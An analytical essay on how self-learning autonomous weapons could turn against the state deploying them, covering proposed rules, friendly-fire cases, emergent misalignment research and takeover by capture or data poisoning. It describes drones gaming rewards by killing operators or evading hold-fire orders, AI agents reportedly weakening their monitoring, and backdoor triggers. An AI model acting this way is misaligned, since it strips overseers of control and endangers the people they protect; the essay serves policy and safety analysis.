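# Why self-learning weapons should not be able to change sides, and who answers for them

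## What it means for a weapon to change sides

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A self-learning weapon is an autonomous weapon whose software keeps changing from experience after it is deployed. Such a weapon might change sides, meaning that it comes to act against the state that deployed it, either because of what it has learned or because someone else has taken control of it. Three proposed rules address this danger: the weapon must not be able to change sides, the state that deploys it stays responsible for what it does, and a state that sells it must make sure that the buyer can keep it secure and use it lawfully.

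Suppose an army unit launches a small armed drone each morning to hunt enemy supply trucks. Its software sorts the vehicles on camera into targets and everything else, and after each flight it adjusts itself using the strikes that the operators marked as successes. In the third week, the enemy captures a dozen of the army's trucks and drives them to the front. The operators steer the drone onto several of them by hand and mark the hits as successes, so the software learns to treat that make of truck as a target. The next morning, the drone takes off and attacks the truck that brought it to the launch site, although nothing on board has broken and nobody has tampered with it.

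### Autonomy and learning

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses a definition of autonomy that several states share. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) counts a weapon as autonomous if, after a person activates it, its sensors trigger the use of force when they detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape, speed or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The weapon need not use artificial intelligence. Landmines meet this definition, as do the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to strike. A drone that only steers itself, or that locks on to a target a person has already chosen, does not meet it.

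SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that people commonly describe these weapons, which governments have been discussing for more than a decade, in much the same way. Not everyone agrees on the definition, however, and learning is one of the points in dispute. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe an influential definition that covers a weapon only if it expands its capabilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. They object that this threshold is so high that it excludes most weapons now in service or close to it.

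Whether a weapon can change sides depends more on when its AI learns than on how much AI it contains. In the simplest arrangement, all the learning happens before use. Developers train a model (a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters), testers examine it, and the developers then freeze it. Engineers call this a locked model. Its parameters cannot change during use, so every copy in the field has the same parameters as the one the testers examined.

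Many armed forces will want something more flexible, because enemies change their vehicles and camouflage. These forces can collect data from the field, retrain the model at base and send out a new locked version every few weeks. Nothing in the weapon changes between releases, and before each one someone can test the new model and reject it. It is less clear how thorough that check must be. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for review after model updates, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that it does not define a "substantial" update that would require fresh validation.

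Online learning removes the pause. The weapon's parameters change while it is in service, possibly mid-flight, so no tester has examined the version that is flying. A weapon that works this way is a self-learning weapon. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes the frequent updates that machine learning permits from the real-time adaptation that online learning adds. The American, Indian, European and Chinese experts whose work it summarises set out their recommendations in *AI MILITARY MODEL PRACTICES FOR TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). They grant that online learning offers continuous improvement, but worry that it "introduces the risk of operating the system in untested states" and makes cyberattacks more likely to succeed.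 They want special care, above all in lethal weapons, but do not propose a ban.

### The three parts of allegiance

A weapon's allegiance, which doesn't imply that it has feelings, consists of whose commands it accepts, whom it treats as friend or enemy, and what goal it pursues. Any one of these can fail while the other two remain intact.

One way a weapon can change sides is by starting to obey the enemy's commands. A drone typically obeys orders that carry the right cryptographic key. If the enemy overruns a control station and loads a new key into the drones stored there, they will accept the enemy's orders and ignore their owner's, even though they can still distinguish one truck from another as well as before. The ICRC lists hacking and spoofing (sending false signals) among the dangers to autonomous weapons that are greater in war than in peacetime.

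The drone's attack on its own launch truck was a failure of recognition. The drone still took orders from the right unit, and its goal was still to destroy enemy supply trucks. The only change was in what it classified as friend or enemy.

A failure of goal is harder to picture. In a hypothetical case, an armed ground robot guards a depot, and its software learns from a score that rises for every hour in which nothing moves inside the fence. The designers meant the score to measure security. After some months, the robot fires on a friendly night patrol. It has correctly classified the patrol as friendly, and no enemy has tampered with its radio, but people moving inside the fence keep the score from rising, and the robot has learned to act in ways that raise it.

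These failures call for different evidence. Confirming that a drone's keys are intact does not show whether it identifies the enemy correctly. The difference also complicates the idea of integrity. A system has integrity when its hardware, software, data and command links are as its lawful operator approved them. A drone with an enemy key has clearly lost its integrity. The drone that attacked the launch truck is a harder case, because the army approved the learning process but nobody approved the result. If approving the process is enough, a weapon can attack its owner's forces with its integrity intact, and a rule that protects only integrity would not cover the attack. It seems better to treat only tested versions of the software as approved.

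### Errors, breakdowns and changes of side

A weapon changes sides when a lasting change in one of the three parts of its allegiance turns it against the deploying state, the state whose armed forces put it into use. The weapon does not have to join the enemy; the depot robot, for example, serves nobody's cause when it shoots at the patrol.

Most attacks by a weapon on its own side will be ordinary errors rather than changes of side. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list misidentification and friendly fire among the battlefield failures to expect from poorly validated AI. They also describe "brittleness", the rapid fall in performance when a model meets conditions outside its training data. In one of their examples, a targeting model trained on forest scenes misidentifies vehicles in the desert. If such a model mistakes a friendly truck for a hostile one, the result may be as deadly as a change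 of sides, but only the weapon's surroundings have changed since it left the factory. The same is true when a decoy or a false marking fools a drone for an afternoon.

Investigators can in principle tell the two apart by running the sensor recordings from the attack through the version of the software that testers last approved. If that version also selects the friendly truck, the fault was there from the start. If only the version from the field selects it, the weapon has changed, and investigators can test it on similar recordings to see whether the change is lasting. This works only if the weapon stores its recordings and the successive versions of its software, and a small drone that explodes on impact may leave neither.

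A breakdown also differs from a change of sides. A drone with a cracked sensor or a jammed rudder may crash into anyone, and so may one whose performance has decayed over months, which engineers call drift. Such a weapon has become worse at its task without turning against its owner. A mine that kills a soldier of the army that laid it has not changed sides either, because it never distinguished friend from enemy. Drift can gradually become a change of sides, though, if the errors begin to fall consistently on the deploying state's own forces.

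The definition also excludes a weapon that learns to attack civilians while sparing its own army. That weapon breaks the rules of international humanitarian law, which limits how war is fought. This law requires those who fight to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain, and to take precautions before and during an attack. It also requires states to determine whether their weapons can be used lawfully. The legal check a state makes before adopting a weapon is called a weapons review. The ICRC holds that human commanders and combatants, not the machine, must fulfil these duties, and that a human being always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. This is demanding even when the weapon's behaviour is fixed, because a person's status and protection can change rapidly before a strike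 (ICRC, 2026). A commander who launches a self-learning weapon must also judge how its behaviour has changed since it was last tested.

### The three rules and where they come from

The first rule requires that a weapon be unable to change sides, so a record of never having done so is not enough. A locked model cannot learn to target a new enemy, but a captor can replace it with another model, and a weapon that allows this would still break the rule.

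The second rule concerns state responsibility, the body of rules on when a state answers for a breach of international law and what it then owes. Before a state has to answer for conduct, the law must attribute it to that state, meaning treat it as the state's own act. The rule would prevent a government whose drone has bombed a neighbour from escaping responsibility by arguing that the drone was no longer its own. The third rule applies to the exporting state, which may be far from the fighting. That state would have to satisfy itself about the buyer's security and conduct, and guard against diversion, the passing of exported arms to a user or a use that the exporter did not authorise.

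It is unclear who wrote the three rules. They resemble proposals that experts from rival states have worked on in unofficial talks. One product of such talks is the *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*, a draft from the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private mediation organisation in Geneva. According to the document, the draft came out of two years of consultation among academics and former officials from the United States, China, Europe and Latin America, with backgrounds in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, weapons design and law. Some had attended the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The Centre wanted to find out whether participants could agree on limits in private, away from public positions, before such systems became too common to restrict.

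The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's short announcement, *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, reports that the experts agreed that "considering" restrictions like those in the code could make the systems safer and reduce the risk of escalation. This is weaker than agreeing to the restrictions. Neither of the Centre's accounts quotes the rules, so there is no good reason to credit the code with any of the three.

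Jack Shanahan, a retired American general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, has described talks that may be the same ones. He recalls in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) that when he joined an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue around 2020, the participants were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code for the use of autonomous weapons. They misunderstood each other until both sides wrote their definitions down. Another participant, a former senior US official, told DefenseScoop about a role-play in which a faulty algorithm causes one country's weapon to kill a pilot from the other. The players concluded that in a tense relationship nobody would believe that explanation. This is a practical argument for the second rule, because a government that could escape responsibility by blaming its software would have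 every reason to do so, and its neighbours could not check the claim.

Governments have endorsed weaker versions of all three rules. On the first, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, commits the endorsing states to measures such as monitoring self-learning systems so that critical safety features do not degrade, and being able to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Those measures prepare for the possibility that a weapon goes wrong, whereas the proposed rule would remove that possibility. On responsibility, China, the United States and 96 other countries agreed in 2019 on guidelines under which humans must remain responsible for using such weapons, though the South China Morning Post notes that the guidelines are not legally binding. Human responsibility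 also differs from state responsibility, since a court can convict a commander without the state paying anything to the victims. The duty on sellers has the least precedent. In the declaration's first version, from February 2023, the American drafters proposed only further discussion of how states might apply its practices to their exports of military AI, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*.

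### Whether it has ever happened

No weapon is publicly documented to have changed sides through its own learning. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems with AI or unmanned capabilities, 14 of them deployed, and report no such event for any of them. The list includes the Lancet, a loitering munition that Russia has used widely in Ukraine and that reportedly selects targets with AI. They call the risks of military AI "not theoretical", but their evidence for particular failures is sometimes indirect. For their example of a model that misreads desert vehicles, they cite a study of how drivers understand a tampered stop sign and an essay on AI errors in general.

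The absence of a recorded case is only weak reassurance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues were arguing for regulation, not compiling a register of accidents, and they do not record which of the 26 systems, if any, learn during use. Armed forces have reasons to keep such incidents secret, and a change of sides could easily be mistaken for ordinary friendly fire. Weapons also have few opportunities to change sides under present practice. The ICRC reports that militaries generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. The ICRC also reports that militaries are investing in swarms, a wider range of targets and more offensive weapons, which would loosen each of those limits.

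## How learning in the field can turn a weapon against its own side

There is no public record of a self-learning weapon changing sides, so anyone judging the danger has to start from how these systems learn. The mechanism is simple enough to work through by hand, and it can go wrong without a malfunction or an enemy hacker.

### One learning step

A learning system repeats a short cycle. It makes a prediction from its sensor data, such as an 80% chance that a vehicle is hostile. Then it receives feedback on what the vehicle really was and adjusts its parameters so that the same input would next time produce a prediction closer to that answer. The size of the adjustment depends on how wrong the prediction was and on the learning rate, a setting engineers choose. The basic cycle does not check whether the new parameters still give good answers about other vehicles.

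A model with two parameters can show the problem. Suppose a drone's software checks two features of a vehicle. The first, t, is 1 if the vehicle sends a friendly identification signal and 0 if it does not. The second, v, is 1 if the vehicle is of a type the enemy uses and 0 otherwise. The software computes a score, s = −4t + 3v, and uses the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), to convert it into a chance that the vehicle is hostile. The drone attacks when this chance is above one half, which happens when s is positive.

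These weights are sensible. An enemy vehicle that sends no signal scores 3, which makes the chance 0.95, and the drone attacks it. One of the army's own trucks scores −4, which makes the chance 0.02. A friendly crew driving a captured enemy vehicle is a harder case. Their signal is genuine but their vehicle is an enemy type, so they score −1, which makes the chance 0.27, and the drone does not attack them.

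Now an enemy crew fakes the friendly signal. The drone can't distinguish their vehicle from the captured one, because t and v equal 1 for both, so it lets them pass. The crew then attacks a checkpoint, and the operators correctly record the vehicle as hostile.

The standard update for this kind of model subtracts the prediction from the outcome, multiplies the difference by the learning rate and by the value of each feature, and adds the result to that feature's weight. The outcome was 1 and the prediction was 0.27, so the difference is 0.73. With a learning rate of 1, both weights rise by 0.73, from −4 to −3.27 and from 3 to 3.73. When the friendly crew drives past again in the captured vehicle, their score is 0.46 and the prediction is 0.61, so the drone attacks them.

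| Vehicle | t | v | Chance of being hostile, before | After one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The army's own truck, with signal | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Friendly crew in a captured vehicle, with signal | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Enemy vehicle without signal | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The feedback was true and the software applied it correctly. But the drone cannot distinguish a friendly crew in a captured vehicle from an enemy crew with a faked signal by its two features, so it applies whatever it learns about one to the other. This enemy only wanted to get past the drone. If an enemy staged such episodes to corrupt the learning, that would be data poisoning, but the drone's calculations would be the same.

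A learning rate of 1 is high. At a rate of 0.1, the same episode would raise the friendly crew's figure only from 0.27 to 0.30, and it would take eight such episodes in a row to push it above one half. A low rate therefore slows this change, but it also removes much of the reason for letting a weapon learn in the field. An army that wants its drones to adapt to a new enemy trick by the next morning will prefer a high rate.

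More feedback can undo the damage if it is accurate. If the operators discover after the attack that the crew was friendly and record this, one update brings the figure back down to 0.32, which helps protect the next friendly crew. But a burning vehicle of an enemy type looks like a success on a drone's camera, and if the operators mark it as one, the figure climbs to 0.77.

The drone may also learn from a biased sample of its encounters. Operators tend to record encounters in which the drone struck a vehicle or a vehicle attacked them. When the drone spares a friendly crew, nobody logs the encounter. The software might therefore learn nothing from dozens of harmless encounters with captured vehicles, while the one hostile encounter changes both weights.

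### Friendly fire without learning

Weapons that don't learn in service also kill friendly forces, so learning adds to an existing risk. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system, which CNAS (2017) describes as highly automated, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. The US Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which fits two shootdowns out of eleven.

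Patriot's other nine engagements were against ballistic missiles, the threat it was there to stop. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot units engaged every ballistic missile that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. In the two shootdowns of friendly aircraft, the system had classified the aircraft as attacking missiles. The Board often lacked the data to establish exact causes, but it identified several weaknesses that had little to do with the interceptors.

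One problem was the system of coded signals that Patriot uses to identify friendly planes. The Defense Science Board found that it "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Links between radars were also poor, so a battery could not count on other air defence systems to correct its picture of the sky. Patriot operated largely automatically, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software. That suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the nine enemy missiles arrived among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

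People also made this kind of mistake in the same campaign. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that they believed was an enemy missile site.

Patriot did not change sides, since its software was not learning from experience. Learning might have helped it. A system that learned from accurate feedback would have met many friendly aircraft whose signals failed, and come to treat a missing signal as weak evidence of hostility. But an enemy pilot can also fly without sending a signal, and the same adjustment would have made his aircraft look less suspicious. Learning can replace one kind of error with another, and whether that is an improvement depends on which aircraft the system meets next.

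A harmful update would also be hard to notice. The Board estimated that the campaign's Patriot units, about 60 in all, could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very rare failures could cause a shootdown. If an update raised the chance of misclassifying a friendly aircraft from one to three in a million observations, the expected number of errors over three million observations would rise from three to nine. But a test on ten thousand recorded flights would almost certainly find no errors in either version.

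The Board recommended giving operators more control over what a battery does. This works only if the weapon does not learn to get around its operators.

### When a reward makes the operator an obstacle

In the example of the captured vehicle, the feedback contained the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a score called the reward, and the system adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring actions more frequent. Designers have to express what they want as a formula for the score. Anything they leave out does not affect the score, and researchers call it reward hacking when a system exploits such a gap. In one simple case, the depot robot fired on a friendly patrol because its score rose whenever nothing moved.

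The best-known military example is a simulation that was never run. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator had to approve each strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator because the operator sometimes refused. When the trainers took points away for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

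The story spread quickly, but Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023) reports that an Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation, and that Hamilton admitted he "misspoke" about what was only a thought experiment. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* adds that the thought experiment came from outside the military, and that Hamilton denied that the Air Force had tested any armed AI in this way, "real or simulated". The story therefore provides no evidence about how a real drone behaves.

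The example of a drone that kills its operator can still be useful as an argument, and invented numbers make it easier to check. Suppose the drone finds ten missile sites, each worth ten points, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. The drone scores 70 points if it obeys and 100 if it kills the operator first. If the designers deduct 20 points for killing the operator, it still scores 80 by doing so, more than the 70 for obeying. A 50-point deduction makes obeying the better choice, but destroying the tower that relays the operator's orders carries no penalty and brings the total back to 100. The designers can penalize that too, but each penalty covers only an act that somebody thought of in advance.

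Hamilton maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He seems to have concluded this too quickly, because the story depends on assumptions that a designer could reject. If the drone needed the operator's approval to fire, killing the operator should have left it unable to fire. The War Zone made this point and also asked why the designers would only deduct points for an attack on friendly forces when they could have blocked it.

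The drone must also have had a chance to discover that killing its operator would raise its score. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that the system has tried and that scored well. A simulator can run millions of missions, including absurd ones, so a system trained there might make this discovery if the programmers had allowed missiles to kill the simulated operator. A drone learning only from real missions would have very few opportunities to do so.

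A slower version of the story seems more likely in the field. A drone might adjust its choice of route after each mission according to how many targets it destroyed. Its operator can forbid a strike by radio, but the drone does not need permission to strike. On some days it happens to fly through valleys where hills block the signal. No prohibitions reach it there, so it destroys more targets, and the software gradually chooses valleys more often. After a month, the operator's orders to hold fire rarely arrive. This can happen even if the software has no representation of the operator. It becomes a change of sides once the drone starts to hit friendly positions that the operator would have ruled out.

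The outcome in this example depends on what the drone does when it receives no order. If it fires unless told otherwise, losing contact raises its score. If it holds fire until somebody approves, losing contact reduces its score to zero, and the software will learn to stay in range. Requiring approval therefore removes the incentive to lose contact, but it also means the drone is no longer an autonomous weapon.

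Civilian software offers a loose parallel. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two AI agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, so it would be wrong to blame a faulty reward. The length of a task may matter too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that long-running models have more opportunities for unwanted actions because they are persistent, and describes new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. A weapon that patrols for weeks has many more such opportunities than a missile that flies for a minute.

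### When new training damages old behaviour

A weapon can also turn on its own side because it has lost something it learned. In the table above, for example, feedback about a vehicle of an enemy type doubled the figure for the army's own trucks from 0.02 to 0.04, because both calculations use the weight on the friendly signal. A real recognition model has millions of parameters or more, and a single update may change most of them. Designers do not normally reserve any parameters for recognising friendly forces.

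A weapon that learns in the field can lose a skill it doesn't practise. Suppose a drone spends the winter on a stretch of the front where it never meets a friendly vehicle. It gets no feedback about friendly vehicles, while every lesson about enemy vehicles changes parameters it also uses to recognise friendly ones. In spring the army moves it to a busier sector, where it fires on the first friendly convoy it meets. Engineers call severe losses of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

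Repeated tuning at base can do similar harm. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that developers who keep adjusting a model for one setting may unintentionally fit it too closely to that setting. In their example, a weapon trained on many climates, including tropical ones, but validated only in temperate parts of Europe may perform worse in the tropics. Such failures can be hard to detect.

In experiments on language models, training on a narrow task has also changed behaviour unrelated to that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80%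 of the time. It also began to give disturbing answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman.

On a set of selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave such answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The newer GPT-4.1 did so about half the time. The team calls the effect emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when it behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

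In their control experiments, training on secure code did not have the effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance for teaching. The researchers suspect that the effect depends on the intention the examples seem to imply. If so, checking training data for harmful content won't be enough, because the flawed code was identical in the harmful set and the harmless one.

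The 20% figure overstates how common the effect is, because the researchers picked those eight questions for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Other training data can have a larger effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

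The strongest reason for caution comes from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, then tested the models by having them complete 240 sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and obedience. One sentence was about what the speaker would do if someone they trusted betrayed them. A large model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun. GPT-4o again showed the effect, but only two of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it consistently.

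Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment appeared late in training. They saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was still no more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. On average, that copy had learned 93% of the task. In five of the seven training runs that went wrong, stopping in time would have kept at least 90% of the new skill, and in the other two, 75% and 87%.

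Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would work. In their runs with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the skill also began to appear before the misalignment, but it kept improving after the misalignment appeared, so stopping early would have lost some of the skill. The two teams disagree more about how much skill a developer has to give up than about which appears first.

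Schreiber and Goldstein's finding is good news for an army that retrains its models at base, because its engineers can save copies, test them and release an early one. It is less reassuring for an army whose weapons learn continuously. The harm in the experiments came from training that continued after the model had largely mastered its task, and these weapons have no natural point at which to stop learning.

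Researchers do not yet agree on why the effects of such narrow training spread. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the spread in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to a pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Suppressing this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4% without any fine-tuning. This is strong evidence about one model, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) considers the general question still open because researchers have tested the rival explanations on different models and data. It also notes that the kind of harm varies with the training. Insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while incorrect advice produces directly harmful recommendations.

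The change may also stay hidden until something triggers it. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a study in which a model trained on a film robot's benevolent goals adopted the opposite goals when told the year was 1984.

None of these experiments involved targeting software, so neither the 20% nor the 40.7% measures the chance that a retrained drone turns on its owner. The model a small drone uses to pick out vehicles is far smaller than those in which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect, and it does not answer questions about ethics or marriage. Ordinary forgetting is the more plausible danger for such a drone.

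The findings matter more for language models that help to plan operations. Using public data that end in 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list two such systems, the American Defense Llama and the Chinese ChatBIT, as demonstrated but not yet deployed. Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse fewer requests and ends up with one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. They also cite a finding that even harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in one class of models. If a planning model chose the targets for a fleet of autonomous weapons, a distortion in that model would affect the whole fleet, even though the model fires nothing itself.

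### The objection that fielded weapons do not learn

Sceptics can reply that most weapons in service use locked models, which cannot change in any of these ways, and they are probably right about present practice. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain about overly narrow definitions, which implies that few weapons expand their own capabilities. But this does not show that few weapons learn at all, since a weapon could change what it classifies as a hostile truck without acquiring any new capability.

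Two recent reports on Ukraine also describe training that takes place away from the battlefield, before the weapon flies. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, describes a scheme that lets up to 12 British defence companies train AI models on Ukrainian battlefield data inside a protected platform, which the data cannot leave. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of recorded footage to train AI for drones. These reports are consistent with the use of locked models but do not prove it, because a drone could start with a model trained this way and keep adjusting it.

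The same war is also producing drones that depend less on their operators. Vasyl Martyshchenko of Radio Svoboda, writing in October 2026 about how Ukrainian forces use AI, quotes praise for software that picks out a target from a kilometre away, when the operator may not see it. His headline describes drones that find and strike without an operator. The Ukrainian news agency UNN was more cautious, reporting in September that AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under electronic jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator. A drone can do all of this with a locked model, so greater autonomy does not show that weapons have begun to learn in the field.

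The pressure to let weapons learn in the field comes from the need to adapt quickly. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports that battlefield technology now changes within months and that Ukraine's military considers faster innovation, including in AI and autonomous systems, crucial for survival. Retraining at base can keep up with that pace. Learning on board becomes more attractive if the enemy begins to alter its vehicles and signals within days, or if jamming prevents new versions from reaching deployed weapons. It is hard to predict whether armed forces will accept the risk.

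If weapons changed by learning in the field, outsiders might not find out. In a response published with Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in an unofficial dialogue with American experts, lists "uncontrolled self-learning" among the errors that people cannot easily understand. He proposes regular reports that log each case in which a system's decisions differ sharply from what its users expected, such as a drone that misidentifies a target. Without such records, even the army using the weapons might struggle to tell whether they were changing.

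A locked model is also less safe than the objection implies. Suppose the army in the earlier example locks its drones and does all its learning at base. The report of the faked signal still arrives from the front, the engineers add it to the training data, and the new version may give a friendly crew in a captured vehicle the same 0.61. If one drone had learned this alone, only that drone would be dangerous, but here the army copies the error to every drone it owns. Unlike with a self-learning weapon, the engineers can catch the error before release, but only if their tests include a friendly crew in a captured vehicle.

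## How an enemy, a captor or a supplier can take a weapon over

Locking a model prevents a weapon from changing sides through learning, but people can still take the weapon over. An enemy can seize the link that carries its orders. A captor can put it back into service, and a saboteur can corrupt the data or parts that go into it. The company that supplied the software may keep the power to alter or withhold it. Learning makes some of these takeovers much easier but hardly affects others.

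### Seizing the command link

A weapon that receives orders by radio or satellite needs some way to tell its owner's signals from everyone else's. An enemy who gets past that check controls the weapon, because it now accepts the enemy's commands. Learning gives the attacker little help here, since the check normally relies on cryptographic keys rather than learned behavior. It can matter indirectly, because a drone that has learned to work out of contact gives an enemy fewer chances to send it false orders, but its owner also has fewer chances to notice a problem and call it back.

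The best-known alleged takeover dates from December 2011, when Iran obtained an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone, and showed it almost undamaged on television. President Obama acknowledged the loss and asked for the drone back, but how Iran got it is disputed. The Iranian government said its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the drone and landed it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* gave a similar account from an engineer. According to the News Tribune, he claimed that Iranian specialists had jammed the satellite link and then misled the autopilot, so that the drone landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan.

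American officials replied that Iran had merely picked up a drone that had lost contact with its controllers. General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force's chief of staff, said that the service knew the cause and that Iran had nothing to do with it, but SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn’t Down Captured Drone* reports that the Air Force would not release the details. The Christian Science Monitor noted that officials who blamed a malfunction could not explain how the drone had come down in one piece. American accounts also differed, with one official describing a malfunction to the Free Beacon and another pointing to US reports that someone had fed the drone false position signals.

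The hijacking is plausible but unproven, and neither side's word settles the matter, since Iran had reason to boast of it and the United States had reason to deny it. What appears to be an Air Force advisory report from April of that year had already called communications links a "primary target of the adversary".

Even if the engineer's account is accurate, the drone did not change sides in the air. It carried out its own landing routine with a false position and never accepted an Iranian order, much like a drone that a decoy fools for an afternoon. Iran could have made a lasting change only after it had the drone on the ground.

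### Capture and reuse

A captor who holds a weapon has time to study it, copy it or put it back into use. Iran reportedly later built two types of drone based on the RQ-170. Copying has since become common. In 2025 Ukraine produced its own versions of the Shahed-136, the Iranian long-range attack drone that Russia uses against it, and by that December the US military had reverse-engineered the same drone and deployed a squadron of the copies in the Middle East. These cases are better established than the hijacking, but copying a drone only gives a state the design and doesn't let it turn the enemy's own drones against him.

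*Mitigating the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Misuse by Insurgent Groups*, a 2022 law article, finds that states remain the most important suppliers of advanced weapons to armed groups. It mentions the precision-guided munitions that Hezbollah obtained with outside support, though its evidence for them comes from the Israeli military, Hezbollah's enemy. A weapon that a sponsor hands over has not changed sides, because the sponsor wanted the group to have it, but it may later reach someone the sponsor never approved.

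The article also explains that captured or diverted weapons have often done less damage than their new owners hoped because the owners lacked the know-how to operate them well. Groups such as Renamo in Mozambique and UNITA in Angola, for example, could not make the best use of powerful arms they had obtained. Autonomy may weaken this protection, because if the software finds and attacks targets by itself, much of the know-how comes with the weapon.

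To use a captured autonomous weapon, the captor must make it accept new commands and stop it from treating the captor's vehicles as targets. A drone with new keys but its old recognition software would take off on the captor's order and then attack the captor's trucks.

Learning makes the second change much easier. The drone in the earlier example gave one of its own army's trucks a 0.02 chance of being hostile. With a locked model, a captor would have to build or obtain another model and install it. If the drone still learns, a captor who can supply the feedback only has to record the former owner's trucks as hostile. At a learning rate of 1, five such records raise the figure from 0.02 to 0.55, and the drone begins to attack the trucks. At a rate of 0.1, this takes about 50 records. The captor needs vehicles of the right kind and enough time, but does not need to understand the software.

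Losing a locked model is in one respect more dangerous than losing a self-learning one, because every copy has the same parameters. A captor who extracts the model from one drone can experiment on it and find out which vehicles the rest of the fleet would overlook. A self-learning drone reveals less about the others because each has learned from different experiences.

### Corrupted data and components

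An enemy may also be able to turn a weapon before its owner deploys it, by poisoning the data from which its model learns. Data poisoning means inserting harmful examples into that data, often to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. In a targeting model, the trigger might be a marking that makes the model identify a hostile vehicle as friendly. This backdoor would cause a recognition error, but others could affect the weapon's goal or serve as a secret command.

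In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020), Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, described a series of unofficial talks. Fu warned that another country might contaminate a military's training data and lead commanders to make misguided decisions. Allen said the participants had discussed whether states should agree to prevent attacks that make a system mistake civilian targets for military ones.

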